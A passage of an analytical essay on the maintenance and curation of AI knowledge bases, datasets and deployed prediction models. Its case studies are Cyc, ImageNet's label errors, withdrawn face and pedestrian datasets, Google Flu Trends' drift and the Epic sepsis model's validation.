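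Cyc spent lavishly on curation, but it did not pay for everything the critics want, and it left outsiders with very little evaluation. Its maintenance is harder to judge. The staff had a tool that flagged any new assertion that seemed to contradict an old one, which is more than XCON's maintainers had in 1980. But one of the former employees described finding systems that duplicated each other, written 20 years apart, with no indication of which still worked.

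### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against projects like Cyc comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computers they have now, which leaves building in human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. This helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying, but the gains level off and the built-in knowledge can make it harder to use more computation. Meanwhile, the price of computation keeps falling, so much more of it becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. General methods that can use it, such as search and learning, then overtake the hand-built ones.

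Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs built around human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-coded knowledge of words and sounds. He also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity.

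Cyc fits the pattern well, though it is not one of his four examples. Lenat was right that books rarely state common sense outright, but they contain indirect traces of it because people write about a world in which it holds. A language model trained to predict enormous amounts of text can pick up these traces. To find assertions worth adding, Cyc's staff looked for sentences such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." A reader knows that the wet head belongs to the horse, so the staff added the facts that horses have heads and barns don't. Language models now work out what such pronouns refer to without anyone writing those facts down.

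Lenat's original bet was still defensible in 1984, when nobody had the text or the computers to train such a model and would not have them for a few decades.

Sutton's argument has weaknesses too. Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, replied within a week that human ingenuity was still involved, because people had built knowledge about the world into image-labelling networks by designing them to recognize an object wherever it appeared in the picture. Sutton also draws his evidence from four areas where general methods won and does not count the cases where built-in knowledge held up, so we can learn little from the essay about how often to expect the pattern.

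### Somebody still has to check

*The Bitter Lesson* is about how knowledge gets into a system. Sutton had addressed whether anyone needs to check that knowledge afterwards 18 years earlier, in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), which mentions Cyc by name. He argued that as long as people have to find and correct the errors in a system's knowledge, the system will stay brittle and can't grow beyond what people can monitor. Early chess programs had this problem. As programmers added more advice, the rules increasingly interacted in unexpected ways, and the programs needed constant maintenance.

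A program that searches can check whether a move is good by examining the positions it leads to. But IBM's Deep Blue could not search to the end of a game, and it relied on a scoring method that people had tuned and the program never assessed. Cyc was much less able to check its knowledge. It could store the assertion that birds have wings, but it could not observe birds to verify it.

Sutton wanted machines to check their own knowledge, but he did not think this would be easy. In a note written a day earlier, Sutton (2001) observed that it takes few words to say that there is a book on the table, but verifying it involves seeing the book and feeling it when you pick it up. If a system can't keep its own knowledge correct, people have to do it.

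Chess is an easy case because the rules determine who won. There is no comparable test of whether a chatbot has described a city's labour law correctly. New York's chatbot ran on a language model, so nobody had to write it a rule about workers' tips, but somebody still needed to compare its answers with the law. More computation would not have given it information about a law passed after its training, either. Learning methods also create curation work of their own, since a speech recognizer trained on careless transcripts will learn the mistakes in them. Sutton's argument is a good reason to avoid writing knowledge by hand when a general method can acquire it, but not to skip checking the data, testing the system or keeping it up to date. Some knowledge is also still written by hand, as developers now pay specialists to write training examples for language models.

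### Lenat's answer

Lenat never accepted that learning from text would be enough. In 2023, he and Marcus argued that language models produce what is plausible, which is often but not always correct. In one of their examples, ChatGPT said that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Newer models don't make this mistake, but Lenat and Marcus's complaint about explanations has held up better. Cyc can show each step behind a conclusion and where each piece of knowledge came from, which matters a lot in fields such as medicine.

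Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models. Cyc could check a model's output, work out what else follows from it, and generate true statements to train the model on. The model could draft assertions for Cyc. When GPT-3 translated a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, it represented the date, not the person, as doing the touching. Lenat and Marcus thought Cyc might be able to repair such drafts more easily than it could translate English on its own. They reported no measurements of how well any of this worked.

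The plan also shows where Cyc's progress had stalled. Lenat and Marcus conceded that its knowledge was often not broad or deep enough and that its English was not as good as the chatbots'. Cyc was supposed to learn by reading, but after 39 years it needed a language model to help translate English into logic, a step required before Cyc can check a chatbot's sentence.

Later judgements of Cyc have mostly been unfavourable, though people disagree about what went wrong. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called it a "magnificent experiment" and concluded from it that logic alone is not enough. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) agrees with Lenat and Marcus that language models are unreliable, but says Cyc's reception outside Cycorp was lukewarm, possibly because the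 system was closed. Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that secrecy and insularity made the failure worse. Liu's essay is openly polemical in places, but people who wanted Cyc to succeed agree with it about the secrecy.

### Paying for the right work

Cyc's spending on careful, unglamorous work did not ensure that it was the right work. At Digital, the team could trace a wrong configuration to the rule that needed fixing, and the factory benefited from the repair. Cycorp's staff chose much of their material by reading random passages and asking what the writer had taken for granted. Even if every assertion they added was true, they would not know whether adding a million more like it would make Cyc better at anything.

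Under Lenat's plan, Cyc should have needed less and less help to turn ordinary English into correct assertions as its knowledge grew. His team could have tested this with little extra work. Two people testing it full time for forty years would have added 4% to the project's 2,000 person-years. Cycorp published occasional figures. In 2006 its researchers reported that one system for translating English into Cyc's logic, which used Cyc to verify the results, produced correct sentences about half the time. At that rate a person has to review every sentence, so Cyc couldn't add knowledge from text by itself. If Lenat's team had published results from the same test every year from the late 1980s, Cyc's funders could have seen whether the hand-written knowledge was bringing the program closer to reading, and stopped paying for more if it wasn't.

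## ImageNet: a dataset paid for once and corrected by others

American speech researchers had the kind of regular, published test that Cyc lacked, because their main sponsor insisted on it. Their field had already lost its funding once. Mark Liberman, the linguist who founded the Linguistic Data Consortium, says there was no US research money for speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986. He blames criticism from John Pierce, an eminent Bell Labs engineer, who complained in 1969 that speech researchers spent a lot of money on elaborate systems and learned nothing certain from them.

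Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, restarted the funding in 1986 with an answer to Pierce. DARPA would pay for data that all the teams shared, and NIST, the US standards agency, would test the results as a neutral body. Wayne wrote in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* that the programmes "emphasize objective performance evaluation".

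The teams trained their systems on recordings that came with human transcripts. NIST then gave them new recordings, collected the systems' transcripts, and calculated each system's word error rate:

(S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words in the correct transcript, and S, D and I are the numbers of words the system replaced, dropped and added. If someone says "show me flights to Boston" and the system writes "show me flight to Austin", it has replaced two words out of five, so the error rate is 40%. Because each round used new recordings, the benchmark got routine maintenance.

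Liberman says that researchers who at first objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, because they could see at once from a trusted score whether a change had helped. Some groups took part without any DARPA money. Church and Hestness argue in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (2019) that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. They attribute the shared tasks and leaderboards now common in computer vision to this programme's success.

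Liberman and Kenneth Church both worked in the field and approved of the outcome, and nobody knows how the field would have done without the tests. In 1992 John Prange of the National Security Agency said he worried that the speech groups were using similar methods and that the tests might be steering them towards whatever was easy to score.

### Building ImageNet

Computer vision also had shared datasets, but the commonly used ones were small, with tens of thousands of images at most. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, thought the lack of data was holding the field back, and in 2007 she started building ImageNet. By her own later accounts, colleagues advised her to work on something more useful for getting tenure, and she failed to win the federal grants she applied for. She first planned to pay students $10 an hour to find and label pictures, but worked out that this would take about 90 years.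 Her team turned to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where almost 50,000 people in 167 countries eventually worked on the dataset.

Nobody can keep thousands of categories in mind at once, so the team asked workers a yes-or-no question about one category at a time. It took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. For a category such as "tiger cat", the team searched Flickr and the wider web for pictures. Workers saw a grid of the results with the category's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and clicked every picture that contained a tiger cat. About ten workers judged each image, and the team kept it if enough of them agreed.

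By 2009 the team had more than 3 million labelled images. The full collection grew to over 14 million images in 21,841 categories, according to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). For an annual contest, the team chose 1,000 categories with about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The test labels were secret, so most researchers have measured their models on the validation images.

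The contest made ImageNet famous in 2012. AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, failed to include the right category in its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable numbers, far too many to set with the older datasets. Fast graphics processors also contributed to its success. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) notes that methods that did well on ImageNet usually did well on other tasks too. The money spent on labelling ImageNet has probably done as much for AI as any other spending on labelling.

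### How many labels are wrong

The 2009 ImageNet paper reported that independent reviewers had found 99.7% of a sample of images correctly labelled. That sample came from an early version of ImageNet, not from the contest images, whose labels later researchers found to be much less accurate.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a model to find suspicious ones. For each image, a model that had not been trained on it estimated the probability of every category. They compared these probabilities with the recorded labels across the dataset to estimate how often images from one category carried the label of another. Adding up these mismatches gave an estimated error rate,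 ρ. In a dataset of *n* images, they flagged the ρ × *n* images for which the model rated the recorded label lowest relative to the best alternative.

For each flagged image, five crowd workers then chose the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the recorded label as an error if fewer than three workers chose it. In ImageNet's validation set, the model flagged 5,440 images and the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the 50,000 images. The average error rate for the ten datasets was 3.3%, and rates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for quick sketches.

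These are minimum figures, because the workers never saw the images that the model had not flagged. Expert reviewers therefore checked a sample of those images, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with the crowd workers' five. They found errors in 16%, which would put the total for ImageNet near 20%. But in more than half of those cases, the recorded label and a second label were both right. Counting only labels that were wrong, the experts' figures imply a total of about 9%.

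The most thorough check so far gives a similar number. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators go through the whole validation set and draw a box around every object that stood out. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that contained nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the images should have had more than one label.

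Many of the mistakes come from the yes-or-no question. ImageNet has separate categories for tigers and tiger cats, but workers who were asked about tiger cats did not see "tiger" as an alternative, and many tigers got through. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, estimate that they make up nearly a quarter of the tiger cats in the training set. They give other examples:

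- Only one of the 50 validation images labelled "black-footed ferret" shows one. Most show domestic ferrets, which have no category of their own.
- All the validation images labelled "canoe" show kayaks.
- In 34 of the 50 validation images of planetariums, the building is the same one in Buenos Aires.
- WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the images in that category show sunglasses, which also have a category of their own.
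- The training set contains copies of 797 validation images, each under a different label.

More votes would not have prevented most of these errors, because ten people who can't tell a ferret from a polecat will tend to make the same mistake. A subject expert might have prevented some of them. More than a quarter of the contest images show wild animals, yet *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022) reports that the builders consulted no wildlife experts. Working with ecologists, Luccioni and Rolnick found that 11.5% of the 269 wild-animal categories lacked a clear definition and 11.9% overlapped with others.

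### Did the errors change which model won?

People use a benchmark mainly to compare models, so label errors do the most harm if they make a worse model score higher than a better one. Researchers also worried that years of tuning models on the same 50,000 images had made the scores meaningless.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building a new set of 10,000 images. They used Flickr photos from the same period and copied the original instructions and grids. All the models did worse, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 83% to 72%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and the new scores followed a straight line:

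new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each further point of accuracy on the old set brought slightly more than a point on the new one. It would have brought less than a point if researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old images.

The new images were probably just harder. When Recht and colleagues used only the images that the most workers had picked, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) then found a problem with how the new images had been matched to the old ones. Ten votes measure only roughly how clear an image is, so some of the new images that seemed as clear as the originals had scored well by chance. Correcting for this left 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop unexplained.

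Recht and colleagues' design could not detect models that had learned the quirks of the labelling procedure, because the new labels came from nearly the same procedure. Beyer and colleagues kept the old images but changed the procedure, so they could look for this. They used several models to generate candidate labels for each image. For the 24,889 images where the models and the original label did not all agree, five people judged up to eight candidate labels side by side. A model's answer counted as correct if it matched any label these people accepted.

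Among the weaker half of the models, each point gained on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half. Some of the recent progress had come from predicting the old labels' quirks. For example, a photo of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time for this category. The best models matched it 71% of the time, so they must have learned which object the original labeling procedure tended to name.

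By 2020 the two best models were slightly more accurate than the original labels researchers were grading them with. They matched the new labels about 90.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the original labels.

The models still ranked in much the same order, and better labels mainly shrank the gaps between them. The top model led the second by 0.8 points on the original labels and by 0.01 on the new ones.

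Northcutt and colleagues also found that correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of 34 models. The order changed drastically only when they looked at the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. On those images a small network, ResNet-18, went from last place to first when they replaced the original labels with the corrected ones. The much larger NASNet fell from first to 29th. These images have little influence on the overall score because there are so few of them:

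overall accuracy = (1 − *N*) × accuracy on the other images + *N* × accuracy on the relabelled images

In ImageNet, *N*, the share of relabelled images, is 2.9%. Suppose a large model gets 80% of the other images and 50% of the relabelled ones right, and a small model gets 78% and 65% (invented numbers). The large model then leads by about 1.5 points, and the small one would draw level if *N* were about 12%. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 at about 9%. A company is therefore more likely to choose the worse model if its own data has more label errors than ImageNet and it compares models by their scores on uncorrected labels.

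The way Northcutt and colleagues chose the images may have exaggerated the reversal. They used ResNet-50 to flag the images, and the corrected labels were the ones it had suggested, which probably helped both it and the similar ResNet-18. But Volkov and colleagues found a similar pattern without that step. EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten models they tested, correctly classified 36% of the single-label images whose original label was wrong. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that scored almost 14 points lower overall, correctly classified 46%. The annotators saw suggestions from general-purpose models in a second round of checking, which may have favoured GPT-5.4 a little. Still, models trained on ImageNet's labels seem to learn some of the mistakes in them.

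Beyer and colleagues also made the kind of before-and-after comparison needed to test the reliability claim. They used a strong model to find training images whose labels looked wrong, removed about 10% of the training set, and retrained the same networks. Measured against the new validation labels, ResNet-50's accuracy rose by 0.3 points with the usual amount of training and by 1.7 points with ten times as much. Poor training labels had reduced the model's accuracy, but only slightly.

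### Who corrects a finished dataset

ImageNet's builders did some of the upkeep themselves. They ran the contest until 2017. *Automating Ambiguity* recounts that they later planned to remove 1,593 of the 2,832 categories of people, many of which had offensive names. But the contest set contains very few categories of people, so this did little to correct its label errors.

The people who found and corrected those errors worked elsewhere, at places including Google, MIT and the Czech Technical University. Nobody had assigned them the job, and none of them could issue an official correction. They published better labels for anyone to use, but Volkov and colleagues report that most researchers still use the 2012 labels. Scores based on new labels could not be compared with a decade of published scores.

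The corrections also contradict one another. Kisel and colleagues found that 57% of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one earlier study, and that the studies agreed on fewer than three in five of these. Anyone who wanted better labels had to choose between several versions, with no owner of the dataset to settle which was right.

An official correction would have been worth paying for. If two reviewers spent 67 seconds each on every validation image, the job would take about 1,900 hours, or roughly one person-year. It would take longer in practice, judging by Volkov and colleagues' experience. They had expected to write reliable instructions before labelling the images, but had to revise them repeatedly as new questions came up, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. McDermott had the same trouble with XCON's specialists, who remembered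 exceptions only when they saw the program make a mistake. Even ten person-years would be a small amount of work for a benchmark this popular. By late 2024, researchers had cited the original ImageNet paper more than 76,000 times.

In 2012 there was little reason to spend money on correcting the labels. The best model had a top-five error rate of about 15%, almost 11 points lower than the runner-up's, and no plausible number of label errors could have hidden that lead. By 2020 the two best models were less than a point apart, and the share of wrong labels was far larger than that gap. Leaving the labels uncorrected from then on looks like underinvestment, though not a disastrous case, since the errors seldom changed the models' ranking.

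Checking the 1.2 million training images by hand is much harder to justify. It would take more than twenty person-years at the same speed, and Beyer and colleagues got their gains with an automatic filter.

DARPA could pay for new test data because it was one sponsor with an interest in the whole field. ImageNet's thousands of users would each have gained a little from better labels, but none had much reason to pay for corrections that would benefit everyone, particularly because repairing an old dataset probably earns less academic credit than releasing a new one. Volkov and colleagues think the same pressures now affect benchmarks for current models.

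### Datasets that stay in use after withdrawal

Creators who want to fix a released dataset may no longer control it. DukeMTMC consisted of video from eight cameras on Duke University's campus, and *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) notes that the dataset's creators used the footage without the consent of the people in it. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's large collection of face photos. Both datasets were withdrawn by their creators in the first half of 2019, after critics objected to how the creators had collected the data and how others were using it.

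Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined a fifth of the papers that cited DukeMTMC or a derivative of it, and did the same for MS-Celeb-1M. In papers published in 2020, after both datasets were withdrawn, they found 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M. If the sample was representative, the totals were about 365 and 270.

Most of these papers used derived versions, such as a set of cropped pedestrian images that other researchers had made from the Duke videos. Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets containing its images were still available. MS-Celeb-1M was still on file-sharing sites, and 20 software repositories offered models trained on it. The licence allowed only non-commercial research, but just three of the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues had identified passed on that restriction.

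The creators had also not clearly told people to stop using the data. The DukeMTMC website no longer loaded, and the MS-Celeb-1M site contained only filler text. Microsoft told a reporter that it had removed the data because "the research challenge is over". A student who downloaded a derived version in 2020 could easily have missed that anything was wrong.

There is weak evidence that use of MS-Celeb-1M later declined. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects still using it in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier count. But its search relied on Googling the dataset's name, which could easily miss projects.

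In 2020 the creators of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures, withdrew it after other researchers found racist and misogynistic categories in it. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports their explanation that the set was too large, and the pictures too small, for people to check properly. Even at the crowd workers' pace of five seconds an image, one pass would take almost 60 person-years, so withdrawing the set took far less work than curating it. Some of the images stayed in use, because CIFAR-10, one of the ten datasets that Northcutt and colleagues checked the following year, is a relabelled selection from Tiny Images.

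## Flu Trends and the Epic sepsis model: health predictions without enough upkeep

Predictions about people can become less accurate as the people change, whereas an ImageNet photo of a kayak labeled "canoe" is no more wrong now than it was in 2012. Digital knew when a new product had made XCON's rules out of date, but those who run a prediction model often get no such notice that it has become less accurate.

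Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches, was wrong in the same direction for about two years, although the data needed to correct it came out every week. By contrast, the Epic sepsis model, which warns hospital staff about a deadly reaction to infection, performed poorly from the start, and the hospitals that used it had to do much of the work of finding that out.

### How Flu Trends worked

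The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, collects weekly reports from doctors on the share of visits that are for flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. In studies that tested such patients during flu season, between 20% and 70% had flu, according to *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*. The CDC's figures take time to compile. Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate the same share one to two weeks sooner, on the theory that people who feel ill search for their symptoms.

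Google's engineers compared 50 million common search queries with the CDC's past figures, kept the 45 that matched best, and combined them in a simple model, which *Social media: A new tool for outbreak surveillance* describes:

log odds of a visit for flu-like illness = *a* + *b* × log odds of a flu-related search

The log odds of a share *p* is the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). The engineers chose *a* and *b* to fit the CDC's figures for 2003 to 2007. Both shares are small, so if *b* is close to 1, doubling the share of flu-related searches roughly doubles the estimate. In the 2007–08 season, which was not used to build the model, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures across nine regions (1 would be a perfect linear relationship).

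### Two misses with different causes

Flu Trends missed the first wave of a new strain of H1N1 flu that reached the United States in spring 2009. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) traces this to how the engineers picked search queries. They had 50 million candidates and only 1,152 CDC data points to match, so many queries were bound to fit by chance, or because they became more common every winter, as flu does. The engineers removed searches about high school basketball by hand, but the paper still describes the resulting model as "part flu detector, part winter detector", which made it less suited to detecting an outbreak in spring.

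Upkeep could not have prevented that miss, because the fault was in the original design, but it did help afterwards. In September 2009 Google updated the model with data from the start of the pandemic. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) compared the old and new models with the official figures in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a joint evaluation by Google and CDC staff. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, the new model did better on the second wave.

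Google then left the 2009 model running until October 2013. From August 2011, it overestimated flu in 100 out of 108 weeks. Its estimates for the 2011–12 season were more than 50% too high. In the following season, they reached more than double the CDC's figure and peaked three weeks late.

The usual explanation was that alarming news about flu led healthy people to search for it. Lazer and colleagues think this may have contributed but can't explain two years of errors, particularly since earlier flu scares hadn't caused similar problems. They suspect changes to Google's search engine. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could prompt more searches about flu remedies, or about how to tell flu from a cold, even if no more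 people were ill. Searches of both kinds closely tracked Flu Trends' errors.

This evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the 45 queries. If Lazer and colleagues are right, one group at Google would have damaged another group's model by improving its own product. That would be an example of the entanglement that Google engineers described a year later in their paper on technical debt.

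### A worked example of drift

For example, suppose 2% of doctor visits are for flu-like illness, 0.2% of searches are about flu, and a model has learned to estimate the share of visits by multiplying the share of searches by ten. It correctly estimates 2%. The search engine then starts suggesting flu remedies, and the share of searches about flu rises to 0.3%. The model now estimates 3%, although the number of people who are ill hasn't changed.

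Two weeks later the official figure for that week comes out, and it is 2%. Comparing the two shows that the model was too high by a factor of 1.5. Suppose flu has spread since then and the true share is now 4%. The model's estimate is 6%, and the latest official figure is still the 2% from two weeks ago. Dividing the model's estimate by 1.5 gives 4%, which is more accurate than either figure.

The correction works only if the error lasts, as it did for Flu Trends. Lazer and colleagues found that one week's error helped to predict the next week's, and that the errors varied regularly with the season.

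### What recalibration would have gained

Lazer and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the current level of flu. The first was Flu Trends alone. The second used no search data and projected forward from older CDC figures and the time of year. The third combined the two and also used Flu Trends' recent errors. They measured each method's mean absolute error, the average size of its misses in either direction.

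| Method | Mean absolute error | Compared with Flu Trends alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flu Trends alone | 0.486 | |
| Older CDC data alone | 0.311 | 36% lower |
| Both combined | 0.232 | 52% lower |

Projections from CDC data, even data three weeks old, would have given better estimates than Flu Trends. But the searches did contain useful information, because adding them to the CDC data cut the error of those projections by a quarter.

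This comparison is unusually direct evidence for the reliability claim because it uses the same estimates for the same weeks, with and without the correction. Lazer and colleagues chose their method after the errors were known, so a team working in 2011 might have gained somewhat less. But the method required only ordinary statistics and public CDC data, which Google had already used to build the model. Google also had a warning, because a 2010 study had found Flu Trends not much more accurate than a simple projection from older CDC data.

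The correction would probably have cost very little, and I think leaving it out was underinvestment, though it's hard to say how serious. American health officials also had the CDC's figures, which limited the harm bad estimates could do. Flu Trends also covered more than two dozen other countries, and the same correction would have been less useful wherever official figures were slow or poor. Google updated the US model again for the 2013–14 season, and the follow-up paper *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* covered that season. Google stopped publishing estimates in August 2015.

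### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to miss.

Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis. Epic had built it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and Healthcare Innovation dates those records to 2013–2015. The model combines items in a patient's record, including antibiotic orders, into a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. By 2021, 170 Epic customers with hundreds of hospitals between them were using the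 model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published what they described as the first independent test of the Epic sepsis model, titled *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They used records of 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or about 7%.

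Their main measure was discrimination, or how well the scores separate patients who get sepsis from those who don't. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen hospitalisation with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan researchers got 0.63. Tech Brew (2021) wrongly took this to mean that the model was correct 63% of the time. How often a model is correct also depends on the alert threshold and on how common sepsis is.

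Michigan's threshold was a score of 6. Scaled to 1,000 hospitalisations, the results at that threshold were:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 774 |

(Rounding leaves the total one short.) Four common measures come from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model caught: 22 out of 66, or 33%.
- Specificity is the share of other patients for whom it correctly stayed silent, which was 83%.
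- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were right: 22 out of 181, or 12%. Staff had to check about eight patients to find one case.
- Negative predictive value is the share of patients without an alert who really had no sepsis. This was 95%, which sounds impressive until one notices that a model that never gave an alert would have scored 93%.

Staff already knew about many of the 22 sepsis cases the model caught per 1,000 hospitalisations. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis had both an alert and late antibiotics, which is about 5 per 1,000 hospitalisations. The hospital would have had to handle about 38 alerts for each of these patients.

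Epic argued, reasonably, that staff might otherwise have missed the same 183 patients. If checking an alert takes ten minutes (an invented figure), checking 38 takes a little over six hours, which may be worth it to treat one septic patient sooner. But when seven out of eight alerts are false, staff may stop checking them. STAT reports that doctors ignored the alerts and some hospitals turned them off.

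Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also objected to Michigan's threshold. The company said it was low, suited to a rapid response team that wants alerts for a broad group of patients, and that each health system has to choose thresholds for its own staff. But Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. The AUC would have stayed the same because it covers all possible thresholds.

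Epic (2021) pointed to stronger evidence in its favour, an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes for patients. A good outcome study is more useful than any AUC, because a mediocre model can still help if staff respond to it well. The study doesn't show that the model would help at a hospital that has different patients or handles alerts differently.

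### Why Epic's own figures were higher

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from what Epic had counted as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, described two problems with Epic's definition in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when staff intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases staff would recognise, and when. Singh thought this definition had little value to doctors or patients, but he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

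In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered by varying which of the model's scores they counted for 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
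| Only those that also came before staff ordered tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered some test or treatment before the patient formally met the criteria for sepsis. The model's predictions before those orders were slightly worse than guessing. Some of the drop in accuracy is unavoidable, because any model has less information early in a stay. But a model that treats an antibiotic order as a sign of sepsis will look accurate in a test that includes the hours after the order.

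This was a fault in the original design and testing. Drift was probably not the main problem, since when all its scores were counted, the model did at least as well at Michigan as Epic had reported elsewhere. Regular retraining wouldn't have helped, because a new model trained on the same billing codes and start times would have learned the same thing. A test that counted only the scores given before staff first acted could have exposed the fault before release.

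### Alerts in the first weeks of Covid-19

The patients the model monitored also changed suddenly. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts around when each health system admitted its first Covid-19 patient. Three weeks before, the 24 hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. Alerts had risen by 43% while the number of patients had fallen by 35%, so the share of patients with an alert went from 9% to 21%.

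Cancelled operations explain only part of the increase in that share, by keeping fairly healthy patients away. Even if none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts a day among the remaining 6,634 patients would have been only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker than before or ill in a new way.

The extra alerts don't prove that the model had become less accurate. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure that, and many of the extra alerts may have been about people in real danger. But nurses at Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient.

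A daily count of alerts would have shown the change without any doctor having to review a case. Like comparing Flu Trends with the CDC's figures, it takes about as little work as any form of monitoring. But it shows only that something has changed. Deciding whether to raise the threshold, retrain the model or switch it off takes people who understand both the model and the patients, and hospitals had few of them to spare that April.

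### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version trained on Sepsis-3, a definition that researchers commonly use. Under Sepsis-3, patients have sepsis if their organs are failing around the time that staff suspect an infection. Epic also replaced the old formula with many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and let hospitals retrain the model on their own past patients. The new definition still depends partly on what staff do. An infection counts as suspected only if somebody ordered a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treated doesn't count as a case.

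*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of Epic's model on the same patients, across 227,091 visits and hospital stays at four health systems. The old version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one between 0.82 and 0.92. At thresholds that detected 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the old version's alerts were correct, compared with 13% to 26% of the new version's. The new version's alerts were live during the test and may have prompted staff to order the cultures and antibiotics that define a case, which could make the new version look more accurate than it is. However, sepsis rates did not change when the hospitals switched to it.

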